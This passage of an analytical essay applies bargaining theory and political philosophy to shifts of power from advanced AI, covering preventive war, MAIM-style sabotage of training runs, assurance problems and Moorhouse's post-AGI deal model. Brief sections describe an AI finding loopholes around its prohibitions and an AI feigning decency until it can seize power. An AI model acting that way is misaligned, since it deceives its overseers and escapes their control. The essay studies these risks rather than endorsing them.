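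So Basu's reply answers Rawls's argument for power inside a pact but not for power outside one. Like the two states, A and B have no shared body of citizens that could refuse to go along with a breach. If they signed the three-rule framework as a truce, nothing in the four conditions would protect it from a large change in their relative strength.

Power from a lead in AI lies mostly outside any pact. A's lead would come from its chips, electricity and researchers, and no rule in the framework makes A hand them over after four years. A pact could cover that power if A and B ran their strongest systems through a joint agency and took turns directing it. Each would then have accepted the other's turn in advance, as political parties accept an election. But the agency's systems would have to stay stronger than anything either bloc could build alone, or the real power would again lie outside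 the pact.

Within a single country, the answer depends on who controls the AI. A ministry that uses AI within its budget and the law has power that the constitution granted and can withdraw. But a company whose systems could overwhelm the state's would have power without any constitutional basis, and citizens who agreed to let elections decide who governs have not agreed to let the best laboratory decide.

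### When soldiers and officials can be automated

AI could also let those who hold power under a pact escape its terms. An elected government holds its authority on terms that it has to respect partly because it needs so many people to carry out its orders. Kapp had troops in Berlin, but he could not make the ministries work. If the ministries and the central bank had run on software that anyone with the passwords could control, he would have needed far fewer people to cooperate.

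In the numerical example, trying to seize power is worth 8 times the chance of success, while playing by the rules is worth 4.5. Seizing power is therefore the better choice once that chance passes about 56%. Suppose automated police and officials raise the chance of success against mass resistance from 10% to 70%. The attempt is then worth 5.6, so the party has reason to make it even though citizens are as brave and united as before. People are still willing to defend the agreement and coordinate in doing so, which meets Mittal and Weingast's third and fourth conditions, but their defence no longer deters the party.

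Strikes would lose force in the same way. Striking workers can bring down a government that needs their labour, but they have less to withhold if machines do most of the work. The government would also lose less tax revenue by treating them badly. This weakens the second condition as well, because the people who control the machines may no longer expect to do better under the agreement than without it.

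Partial automation might change much less. A government with robot soldiers would still depend on the technicians who repair them and the crews who run the power stations. Resisters could also use AI to organize or to disable the machines sent against them, provided their systems were of comparable quality. The worst case, which isn't inevitable, requires both extensive automation and continued control of it by a few people. A democracy based on self-interest would then have little protection, since it relied on the threat of mass resistance to restrain its leaders.

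### Preventive attack in an AI race

The commitment problem counts against one common argument for states racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The argument assumes that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. If both assumptions hold, the state in second place has the same reason to attack as B does in the example where B's chance of winning falls to 0.3. Anyone who thinks this danger of war is exaggerated must doubt one of the two assumptions, which also weakens the case for racing.

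Writers who apply Fearon's model to AI disagree about the risk of war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios for preventive war and judged its probability low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to start such a war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

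That finding reverses the usual picture, in which the laggard attacks, but it fits the model. A state with a temporary monopoly is a declining power. Suppose A has just pulled ahead and would win a war with probability 0.9, but B will catch up and restore an even balance in the next period. With costs of 0.1 each, the left side of the two-period condition is 1.1, so A attacks. If B trails by only a few months, as Raschka's figures for the best open-weight models suggest, A would not have long to decide. A state in this position does not always attack, however. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to prevent the Soviet bomb.

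Nuclear weapons are the main reason to think the risk is low. Fearon, Kreps and colleagues argue that AGI will not end the major powers' ability to destroy each other. An attacker would have to find and destroy almost every enemy warhead at once, and could never rehearse the operation under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. In Powell's condition, *d* remains very high, and a truce between A and B could survive almost any shift.

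Fearon's case against a near-term disarming strike seems strong. But B has other fears, and it could hardly threaten to use its missiles over school curricula or trade. Fearon expects the greater dangers to be the spread of weapons of mass destruction to small groups and AI-driven subversion that weakens a society's cohesion, and missiles give B no good way to respond to subversion.

Governments will also act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same collection, argues that the fear of an AI-enabled first strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike was technically impossible. Governments can also underestimate a threat. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects China to follow American progress closely and doubts that American projects can keep their secrets. But it also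 notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If B didn't see its decline coming, it would have no reason to attack. The truce would last until A was ahead, and B would then face the poor peace without having weighed it against an attack.

Sarah Kreps thinks most of the danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when each side may misjudge the other, so a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. That would help with wars that start from miscalculation, but not with a commitment problem, which is at its worst when both sides know exactly how power will shift. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939, whose leaders became more willing to fight as they grew surer of Hitler's aims after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia.

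### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states could deter one another from racing for dominance in AI. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for a decisive lead, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin by corrupting a training run through espionage or a cyberattack, and go as far as bombing data centers. No state makes such a bid because each knows its own project is exposed to sabotage.

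MAIM is a truce in the strict sense, because each side holds back only out of fear of what the others would do. It would be a better truce than most if it worked. In the two-period model, B can either fight for everything or accept its decline. MAIM gives B a third option that does less damage than war, which is to destroy whatever would cause the decline. If B's chance of winning would otherwise fall from 0.9 to 0.3, successful sabotage might hold it at 0.7, and B would no longer need to go to war.

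*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher at RAND, an American think tank, argues that the threat is not believable and so probably would not deter progress in AI. According to the essay, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to have intelligence good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking.

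The objection about targets is strongest against bombing. Delaying one training run might take only one well-placed saboteur, and states have carried out similar sabotage before. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant without starting a war. But it only delayed Iran's program, and a delay of months would only postpone A's lead.

The missing threshold is the harder problem. Nuclear deterrence has a fairly clear trigger, since everyone can recognize a nuclear attack. AI progress comes in many steps, and B would have to decide which of them counted as a bid for dominance. If B set the threshold too low, it would constantly be attacking ordinary research, but if the threshold were too high, sabotage could come too late to matter. Fearon's commitment problem recurs on a smaller scale, because at each step B must guess whether it will still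 be able to act at the next one.

MAIM also requires both sides to stay vulnerable, and each has good reason to protect itself. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The advice is sensible for a country that expects attacks, and if B followed it, B would have less to fear from falling behind. But a state that buries its data centers and spreads its work over many sites also escapes the threat of sabotage. If A could afford to do this and B could not, A could sabotage B's projects while its own were safe.

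## Whether commitment to principle survives a shift in power

If A could sabotage B's projects without risk to its own, fear would no longer restrain A, and B would have to rely on A's principles. Rawls expected a party that believes the rules are right to keep following them after it becomes dominant. This expectation can fail in three ways. The party may have only claimed to believe in the rules. It may have believed in them once and later stopped. Or it may still believe in them but break them because it doubts that the other side will keep them.

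A party that never held the principle was keeping a truce all along, so the bargaining models apply to it unchanged. B cannot tell a hypocrite from a believer by their behavior as long as neither could gain from a breach. Doubt about sincerity can destroy an agreement even when both parties are sincere.

### When both sides are sincere

Suppose A and B both believe in the ban on force. Each wants to keep it if the other does, but not alone. Philosophers call this the *assurance problem*. *The Fragility of Consensus* (Thrasher and Vallier, 2013) illustrates it with the payoffs below, with A's listed first. The payoffs reflect everything a party cares about, including its wish to act justly.

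| | B keeps the rules | B breaks them |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rules** | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **A breaks them** | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

If B keeps the rules, A does best by keeping them too, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma. The case also differs from a commitment problem, because neither side will have a motive to break a pact that the other is keeping. But if A expects B to break the rules, it gets 3 by breaking them too and only 2 by keeping them, so mutual suspicion sustains itself just as mutual trust does.

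If A thinks B will keep the rules with probability *p*, keeping them is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) to A. This is more than the 3 A gets from breaking them only if *p* is above one half. The required confidence rises with the damage a breach by B would do. If A could lose its independence by being the only one to hold back, the 2 might become −6, and *p* would have to be above 0.9. A could then be sincere, think it 85% likely that B was sincere too, and still break the rules.

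A secure lead has the opposite effect. If B's breach would hardly hurt A, so that holding back alone is worth 2.9, A needs only about a 9% chance that B will comply. Doubt about B's compliance is therefore most dangerous while the two sides are close or the leader fears losing its lead, and an overwhelmingly strong A could not plausibly use it as an excuse.

### Talk, noise and traffic lights

Rawls's main remedy was public reason, the idea that citizens should justify basic laws to one another by appealing to shared political values. Doing so shows that they accept the shared principles. In his final version, they may also use religious or philosophical arguments, provided they offer arguments from shared values in due course.

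Thrasher and Vallier argue that this makes the signal too noisy. When someone defends restrictions on abortion in religious terms, listeners can't tell whether she accepts or rejects the shared principles. People can also profess commitment whether or not they have it, so talk does little to settle the doubt. Small misunderstandings can then spread. Similarly, traders in laboratory markets have kept trading an asset after its underlying value fell to zero, each taking the others' trades as information.

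The experimental evidence is weaker than the theory. Letting people talk before a game generally makes them more cooperative, but the effect shrinks as they play more rounds. In one experiment, cooperation fell when players could talk before every round. Thrasher and Vallier concede that such experiments mostly involve small groups with little at stake. In their model, keeping the rules is exactly as good as breaking them at even odds, which is a less pessimistic result than their conclusion.

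They propose relying on public rules, which reduce the need for the parties to reassure each other directly. Drivers at a traffic light don't have to signal their intentions or know one another's motives, because each does best by following the light if the others do. A respected court can coordinate people in the same way. This would suit A and B, who have different reasons for their rules and may never find each other's convincing. A joint inspectorate that published its findings on fixed dates might remove a good deal of suspicion.

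A traffic light works because drivers don't want to crash, so someone in a tank can ignore it. Public rules similarly help parties who want to comply and are unsure of each other, but they don't restrain a party that no longer wants to comply.

Fryfogle (2018), in *The Fragility of Convergence*, argues that theories which let people support rules for different reasons cannot maintain assurance either, because they allow such deep disagreement. *In Search of a Stable Consensus* defends Rawls by arguing that citizens can solve the assurance problem through "community-based reasoning", but accepts that this solution is fragile when some people are unreasonable. A and B barely form a community, and neither can be sure that the other is reasonable.

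In 2023 the philosopher Paul Weithman proposed a less demanding account of what stability requires. He reads the early Rawls as describing a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. Each citizen's best reply to others being just is to be just too, as when both sides keep the rules in the table. Rawls later conceded that even a well-ordered society would contain several liberal views of justice, which makes everyone's best reply much harder to work out.

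Weithman therefore replaces the single point with a range. The order is stable if nobody who expects everyone else to stay within the range has reason to leave it. A and B might argue for decades about whether free exit permits a waiting period of a week or a year, and the policy might change several times. The framework would survive as long as closing the border was never either side's best response. Neither side would have to predict exactly what the other would do.

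This is a more realistic picture of a lasting agreement, but Weithman acknowledges that someone still has to show people's desires fit it. He suggests that a desire to live on reciprocal terms would be enough. The difficulty for B is that a large gain in power might weaken that desire in A.

### What voters will give up for democracy

Some of the best evidence on whether people will give up other things they want for their principles comes from research on voting. Americans overwhelmingly say they support democracy. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, tested this by asking a nationally representative sample to choose between hypothetical candidates. They randomly assigned each candidate's party, policies and other traits, and gave some candidates positions that violated democratic principles, such as fair elections, civil liberties or checks and balances. Random assignment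 let them measure how many votes candidates lost by taking such positions.

Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7% of their vote share on average. The loss was 3.5% when the candidates' parties and policies were combined as they usually are in real elections. Only about 13.1% of respondents were willing to vote for the other party's candidate when their own party's candidate took an undemocratic position. Republicans and Democrats were about equally inclined to forgive their own side for what they punished in the other. The vast majority of respondents could tell democratic practices from undemocratic ones, so ignorance doesn't explain this.

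A simple model accounts for much of the pattern. A voter's dislike of a candidate grows with the square of the distance between their policies, and an undemocratic position adds a fixed penalty. Suppose policies run from 0 to 10 and the penalty is 4. If the candidates stand at 4 and 6, every voter between those points will choose whichever candidate respects democracy. If the candidates move apart to 2 and 8, only voters between about 4.7 and 5.3 will. Voters value democracy as much as before, but those who prefer the undemocratic candidate's policies now give up more by voting for the other candidate. In a dispute within A about how to use a decisive lead over B, people would probably have to give up much more to choose democracy than they do in an ordinary election.

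Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, Montana's 2017 special election for the US House of Representatives. On the eve of the election, one of the two main candidates assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so they could compare how postal and election-day votes shifted within each precinct. Voters crossed party lines to punish the assault only in moderate precincts.

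Later work qualifies this result. Scoggins (2022), in *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?*, combined many such experiments and found that voters reliably punish undemocratic behaviour on average, but that an important subset of contests differs from this average. In another set of experiments, the penalty rose from 11% to 17.9% when people could vote in several races on the same ballot, presumably because they could reject one candidate and still support their party elsewhere. PsyPost's *Why do voters support candidates who undermine democracy?* describes a study in which people with a liberal idea of democracy punished violations much more than people who thought anything a majority supports is democratic, so some voters who seem to abandon a principle may have held a different one from the start.

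A German experiment also provides direct evidence that doubt about others matters. FORRT's *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, summarizes the experiment, in which Freitag and colleagues corrected people's mistaken beliefs about how committed their political opponents were to democracy. On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to subvert democratic norms was 0.19 among those who received the correction and 0.25 among those who did not. The earlier study had found the same kind of effect. Assurance therefore helps, though about three quarters of the willingness remained.

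These experiments are weak evidence of how a government or company would behave with a decisive lead. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who stands on principle gives up very little, whereas a government that held back might give up enormous power. The experiments may therefore overstate how much people will sacrifice for principle. But they also leave out the checks on governments, such as courts, treaties and officials who can resign, and the checks on companies, such as boards and employees whose work the company needs.

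They are more informative about whether A's voters would remove a government that broke the framework. A government with 51% support that lost 3.5% of its votes would fall to about 49% and lose a two-party race, but one with 55% would still win comfortably. The actual loss of votes could be smaller because the victims would be foreigners. Dominant states do sometimes accept losses to uphold a principle. After banning its own slave trade in 1807, Britain used the world's strongest navy for decades to suppress other countries' slave trading, spending considerable money and losing many sailors.

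### When belief follows power

A sincere party may also change its mind. Around 408, Augustine, bishop of Hippo in Roman North Africa, wrote that he had once opposed forcing anyone to join the church. He changed his view after seeing imperial laws bring members of a rival church, the Donatists, into his own. He thought fear of these laws had converted his home town, which had sided with the Donatists.

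Augustine was not necessarily a hypocrite. He thought he was learning from evidence, but that evidence existed only because the emperor's power backed his side. A version of B that now believes forced worship is worthless could change its view in the same way. Once B is strong, some official will try a little pressure, a few doubters will return and seem grateful, and B's theologians will have to explain why force appeared to work.

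Such changes become more likely over long periods. Suppose each of the three parties independently has a 2% chance per decade of permanently losing its moral reason for the ban on force. After two centuries, the chance that all three still have their reasons is 0.98^60, or about 30%. If A is dominant, C's safety depends mainly on A, and the chance that A still has its reason is about 67%. The 2% is invented, but a permanent framework would need either an extremely low real figure or some way of bringing people back to the principle.

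### Whether a consensus needs moral convergence

Better reasoning may not give A and B the same reasons for restraint. It eventually would if advanced AI led everyone toward the same moral truth, but William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that this is unlikely. They ask whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and would also want to act on it.

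They think present agreement is a poor guide to future agreement. People with different values all want health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology has supplied them in abundance, people will turn to what they value for its own sake, which differs from person to person. Many people also conform because unusual views bring social penalties. For example, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, under heavy pressure from the federal government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done little moral reflection so far, so views that are close now may end up very far apart after much more of it.

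Their main argument applies whether or not there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If there are, they may strike most people as alien, so people may avoid learning them or decline to act on them. If there are none, nothing leads people who start with different intuitions and reflect in different ways to the same conclusions. Even two people who want to maximize happiness could disagree about which experiences are happiest and what kinds of mind should have them.

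This is a strong case against expecting agreement on the best future. But an overlapping consensus requires only that each worldview keep a moral reason for the same few rules. The values of A and B could diverge for a thousand years, and the two could still agree not to invade each other.

The argument still matters for the framework, because the reflection that leads people to different ideas of the good could also remove their separate reasons for accepting the rules. Suppose that after long study with AI advisers, B's theologians conclude that God does accept coerced worship. A and B may be no further apart than before, but B has lost its reason to allow free exit. A consensus needs each worldview to keep the beliefs that support the rules. This condition differs from convergence but may be just as hard to guarantee.

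Forethought is more hopeful about trade. For example, a group that wants to settle the Milky Way and a group that wants more distant galaxies could strike a deal that gives each nearly everything it wants. But such deals are less promising if only a few people hold power, and a party can also extort concessions by threatening to create things others consider terrible. Trade has the same defect as a truce for a party as weak as C.

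Growing wealth could still make it easier to act on principle, because the gains from violating it would matter less. If seizing C's land would add a hundredth of one percent to A's wealth, A needs only a slight preference for leaving C alone. This seems a better reason for optimism than any prediction about moral progress. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that some people always want more, and that the very rich are not especially generous. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their fortunes could earn. A's wealth also doesn't protect C if A objects to how C's people live and wants to change it.

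### Being nicer than Clippy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith addresses that kind of interference in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024). Clippy is an imagined AI that values only paperclips and would kill everyone to use their atoms. Carlsmith observes that someone who cares only about filling the universe with happiness would have a similar reason to kill everyone, since human bodies are an inefficient use of matter. He thinks decent people not only have different tastes from Clippy but also give some weight to what other agents want and respect boundaries around other people's bodies, property and private lives, even when they are strong enough to ignore those boundaries.

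To test this, Carlsmith imagines a group of law-abiding people whose hobby is making paperclips. They are kind, talented and hard-working, and through fair dealing they become more powerful than everyone else combined. They never harm anyone, and everyone else keeps a generous share of resources, but most of the universe becomes paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it differs greatly from murder or theft, and that a difference in values does not by itself justify force. He would extend the same tolerance to peaceful AI systems with values unlike ours, at least if they matter morally.

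The view gives A a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on B's strength or on any merit in B's way of life. A may think that C's people waste their lives and still believe they have the right to do so. Carlsmith allows intervention against serious harm such as torture or child abuse, so A and B could still fight over what counts as harm. B's methods of raising children would be an obvious case.

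One reader of the essay objected that a powerful party should keep its options open, since it might later discover a morally far better use of the universe and could always hand over power then. Carlsmith replied that the same argument would let a small group of programmers take power from the rest of humanity until they worked out what was right. The reply is convincing, and it also applies to A if it offers to hold C's land in trust. A principle of restraint has to bind the strong party before that party has decided whether the principle is correct.

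A harder objection to answer from the discussion is that a ruthless agent can respect boundaries while a good reputation is useful, then seize power when it can get away with it. Other things being equal, it will end up controlling more of the future than an agent who really is nice. Few people can fake decency for decades, but AI systems might, and they could copy themselves where a person would need allies. Carlsmith thinks AI systems and people may have comparable power for part of the transition, when cooperation would still be worthwhile. That is a reasonable hope for the transition, but it leaves open whether nice agents would still be in charge afterwards.

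### Principles carried out by AI systems

A's people might keep their principles and still break the rules through the AI systems that act for them. If such systems run A's border defences and negotiate with B, the principle has to guide them too. A fully obedient system would follow the principle only if whoever gives the orders did. A system with trained values might refuse an order to invade, but only if those values held in a situation it had never encountered.

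Researchers disagree about whether an AI system's commitment to principle would survive a shift in power. As Carlsmith reads him, Yudkowsky expects a powerful AI system with a few prohibitions added to its goals to find the nearest course of action that the prohibitions don't cover. If it were told never to send troops across another country's border, it might shut down that country's power grid instead, which would obey the instruction but leave the country no safer.

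One reader of Carlsmith's essay was more hopeful, arguing that an AI system could be capable enough to invent new technology and still have a lasting preference for respecting norms, and citing humans as an example. Humans show that this combination is possible, but not that training will reliably produce it. People who gain great power have also often dropped the norms they once kept.

Dominance would be an especially hard case. A's engineers could simulate a decisive advantage over B, but a capable system might recognize the simulation, and no one could observe how it behaves with a real advantage until A had one. The assurance problem also returns, because even if B trusted A's people completely, it would still need to trust systems that A's own engineers might not fully understand.

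Another reader suggested that two AI systems that distrust each other could together build a third, in full view of both, whose only aim would be to carry out their deal. They would then take turns handing it small amounts of their resources. This might work while the two are roughly equal, but if one were dominant, it would have to want the deal enough to hand over power it could keep.

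## Agreements made before anyone knows who will lead

A party that might still lose has a selfish reason to promise the loser good terms, because it could be the loser. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States or China would value a guaranteed 20% of power and resources after superintelligence more than a 20% chance of having all of them. The incentive to share disappears once one side is dominant or has won.

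Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, had already compared such a scheme to insurance, since nobody is sure who will build advanced AI, or where or when. They thought most people would much rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of no power at all.

### Imagined and actual ignorance

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which made the "veil of ignorance" famous, Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own class, talents, religion or idea of a good life, so that none of them could choose rules that favoured themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls argues that they would choose equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and a guaranteed minimum of income and other all-purpose means.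 The veil is a hypothetical test of fairness, and people can apply it even when they already know their place in society.

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock describe someone choosing a rule for a long series of future votes. Because of ordinary uncertainty about the future, he can't tell whether he will be in the majority on any particular issue, so his own interest leads him to a rule that works well for an average member. They compare him to a player helping to write the rules of a game. To do better with a rigged rule, he would have to foresee the issues and their outcomes, gain more on some of them than he lost on the rest, and persuade everyone else to accept the rule.

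An essay in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) points out that Rawls and Buchanan both think rules have authority because people chose them under fair conditions. They differ over what makes the conditions fair.

Behind Rawls's veil, A would not know whether it was A, B or C, or whether it valued choice or faith. The real A knows all of this. It is unsure only about whether it will win, and that uncertainty will end. Buchanan and Tullock recognized that their argument depends on rough equality at the start. They say a group that knows it is dominant would never, on purely economic grounds, give others an equal part in government.

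### Moorhouse's model

In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse worked out what such a deal might be worth to the United States and China. In a simplified example, each controls 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1.

Moorhouse assumes that each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources. Every tenfold increase adds one point, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The winner gets 10,000 units, a utility of 4, and the loser gets 1 unit, a utility of 0. At even odds, the gamble has an average utility of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would give each side 5,000.

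If A wins with probability *p*, the gamble is worth 4*p* to A and 4(1 − *p*) to B. The equal split has a utility of log₁₀ 5,000, or about 3.70, for each. Each side accepts the split if its gamble is worth no more than that, so A accepts when *p* is at most about 0.92 and B accepts when *p* is at least about 0.08. Outside that range the two can still make a deal, but it has to favour the leader.

A will accept no less than 10^(4*p*) units, and B will accept no less than 10^(4(1 − *p*)). The rest of the 10,000 units is the gain from a deal.

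| A's chance of winning | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Gain from a deal, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 98% |
| 0.80 | 1,585 | 6.3 | 84% |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 37% |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 9% |

The gain shrinks as the odds become clear because A's minimum rises by thousands of units, and B's minimum, which was small to begin with, can't fall by nearly as much.

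### What waiting costs

Moorhouse also shows that the expected gain falls over time from any starting odds. Suppose A's chance is 0.8 and next year's news will move it to 0.7 or 0.9 with equal probability. If it moves to 0.7, the gain from a deal rises from 8,409 units to 9,353. If it moves to 0.9, the gain drops to 6,016. The average is 7,685, which is 724 less than today's gain.

The leader may still prefer to wait. If the two sides always divide the gain equally, A, the leader, gets 5,789 units by signing today, or either 5,308 or 6,989 by signing next year. A values that gamble as much as a guaranteed 6,091. B gets 4,211 by signing today but values its prospects next year at only 3,759. B can therefore persuade A to sign now by offering it 6,150 and keeping 3,850, which leaves both better off than if they had waited.

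If both sides are sure to reach a deal next year anyway, this advantage is smaller than the shrinking gain suggests. They would still have 10,000 units to divide, and waiting would only make their shares less certain. In the example, that uncertainty leaves them about 150 units worse off in total, not 724. The larger danger is that one side's lead becomes decisive before they sign.

### How much the assumptions matter

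This result depends heavily on the logarithmic scale. Suppose B's faith values the number of worshippers, so that twice the resources would be twice as good. At even odds the gamble is then worth 5,000.5 units to B, slightly more than an equal split. If A still uses the logarithmic scale, they could agree on 7,000 for B and 3,000 for A, which rewards B for being more willing to gamble. If both valued resources as B does, their minimums would add up to 10,001, more than the 10,000 available, so no deal could satisfy both unless the race would destroy something worth saving.

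A scale between these two gives a narrower range. If utility is the square root of resources, both sides accept an equal split only when A's chance is between about 0.30 and 0.70.

Bostrom and colleagues think that most people's desire for wealth and power levels off fairly quickly, and that a very rich society could almost fully satisfy many such desires with a small part of its output. This seems right about most citizens of A and B, but it is a less safe assumption about the people who end up leading a bloc, or about a movement that wants the whole universe arranged in a certain way.

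The two sides must also roughly agree on the odds. If each believes it has a 95% chance of winning, each will demand 6,310 units, and the demands will exceed the total available. A deal can survive a lot of overconfidence on the logarithmic scale, where it fails only if each side puts its own chance above about 92%, but on the square-root scale the threshold is about 70%. Secrecy makes such disagreement more likely. A side may also avoid proposing an equal split because doing so could suggest that it knows it is behind.

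The basic calculation assumes that the winner will honor the deal. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that powerful parties have often broken earlier deals, and the winner here would face the same temptation as the rising side in Fearon's model. Moorhouse replies in the paper that an attractive deal can be worth signing even if it may not last.

The calculations support this up to a point. Suppose B would honour an equal split if it won but A certainly would not. At even odds, B can expect the equivalent of a guaranteed 71 units, which is worse than the 100 it could expect without a deal. But signing becomes worthwhile for B if there is at least an 8% chance that A would honour the split, or 42% on the square-root scale. These figures assume that signing does not hurt B's chances in the race. A real treaty might require B to slow down or admit inspectors, and B would then need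 more confidence in A.

### What C gets

C has no chance of winning, so the least it will accept is 10⁰, or 1 unit out of 10,000. A and B don't have to offer even that, because their deal works without C's signature. Uncertainty about who will win does protect blocs that might win. If a third contender, D, had the same chance as A and B, the gamble would be worth about 22 units to each of the three, while an equal split would give each of them 3,333.

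Giving C a veto would help it, but A and B would have reason to refuse. Buchanan and Tullock explain that when a decision needs everyone's consent, each person can hold out for the whole benefit of the agreement, so bargaining may take a ruinous amount of time and effort. They also expect people to want something close to unanimity for decisions that could take away their basic rights. C needs this protection for its land and worship, but A and B have less reason to grant it because they already know they are not C.

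Blocs A and B both have reason to want a rule against the strong seizing territory from the weak, because whichever of them loses will be nearly as helpless as C. C's best hope is that they agree to a rule that forbids anyone to do this. Such a rule would cover C, while a promise between A and B to respect each other's borders would not, and Moorhouse's model does not guarantee that they will choose the general rule.

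Bostrom and colleagues offer a moral reason for including C. They argue that everyone bears some of the risk of superintelligence, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI, so fairness entitles her to part of the benefit. C's farmers have the same claim. But this argument will persuade A and B only if they already care about fairness.

### Signing before anyone is wise enough

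Moorhouse concedes that early deals would have people make enormous, binding decisions before they are wise enough. The worry is that they will later see that their reasoning was bad even given what they knew when they signed. This is different from losing a fair bet, as someone whose insured house never burns down has no reason to regret paying the premium.

In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and knowing little about shares, sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A few insiders became extremely rich. If machines did most of the work, people who made a similar mistake with their claims to future resources could not earn back what they lost. B's leaders might give up everything beyond their homeland because their faith had never needed more, and their grandchildren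 might disagree with that decision.

One proposed safeguard is to admit only parties who can show that they understand the deal. Understanding is hard to verify in individuals, as disputes over consent to euthanasia show, and harder in a bloc, where the leaders who pass the test may not be the people who bear the consequences. The parties could also agree that a future AI model may void the deal if it was badly conceived when they made it. Courts already release people from contracts signed under duress, and Moorhouse would allow broader grounds for release. But the winner would have a strong incentive to claim that it had misjudged the terms.

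The parties could also proceed in stages. The first deal might cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with new talks near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Moorhouse acknowledges that whoever was stronger when the talks resumed would get better terms, and that both sides might race to be ahead by then.

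A cap on what each party can commit looks more promising. Moorhouse mentions a limit of 10% of a person's eventual claim on future resources. If A and B adopt the same limit, the winner gives a tenth of its 10,000 units to the loser, which leaves the winner with 9,000 and the loser with 1,001. At even odds, this deal is worth as much to each side as a guaranteed 3,000 units, thirty times the value of gambling without a deal. A would accept it even with a 98% chance of winning, and would gain less by breaking it than by breaking an equal split. The main weakness is that the winner would still have nine times the loser's resources and might be able to take the tenth back.

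### Leaving the details for later

Readers of Moorhouse's Effective Altruism Forum summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, questioned whether the parties should settle so much in advance. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested agreeing only on general principles of exchange and trusting wiser actors to interpret them later. He suspected that wise deals would look quite different from any Moorhouse describes.

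His suggestion would avoid many early mistakes, and it resembles the procedure for revising terms that Gray's view seems to support. It would also give the interpreter great power. If A wins and its own systems decide what "fair exchange" means, B has little insurance left. While they were still equals, the parties would need to choose an interpreter that neither could control, and they might find that as hard as agreeing on shares.

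Another commenter, OscarD, preferred that the two powers build one superintelligence together, with each having some influence over its decisions. He feared that two separate camps would threaten each other, fight, or waste resources in competition as they spread through space. He added that each side may sincerely expect a fair process of moral reflection to vindicate its own values, which would make the joint project attractive to both. One of them would probably be disappointed. Michael Dickens thought that if the two powers could cooperate this well, they should first agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad consensus on how to do so safely.

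A reader of the LessWrong version doubted that some agents need to make specific deals in advance. Such agents could work out afterwards what they would have agreed to beforehand and then honor it, like an insurer that compensates people whose houses have already burned down. This goes further than Gauthier's constrained maximizers, who keep agreements they have actually made. The reader accepted that not every agent will be able to do this in time, and was happy for others to make early deals that would give way to the better, retrospective arrangement if it worked.

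### An experiment with a veil

People who choose a principle under uncertainty may become attached to it, which would matter a great deal once the uncertainty ended. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this in five online studies. They recruited 2,508 people and analysed data from 2,101. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, helped by an AI assistant, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense. In most of the studies, participants believed the other three players were human, although computers controlled them.

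Each participant chose a principle for the assistant, which could either help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who already had good fields. One group chose before learning which field they had, and the other chose afterwards. Rawls had predicted that people behind a veil would favour the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi had predicted that they would maximize the total.

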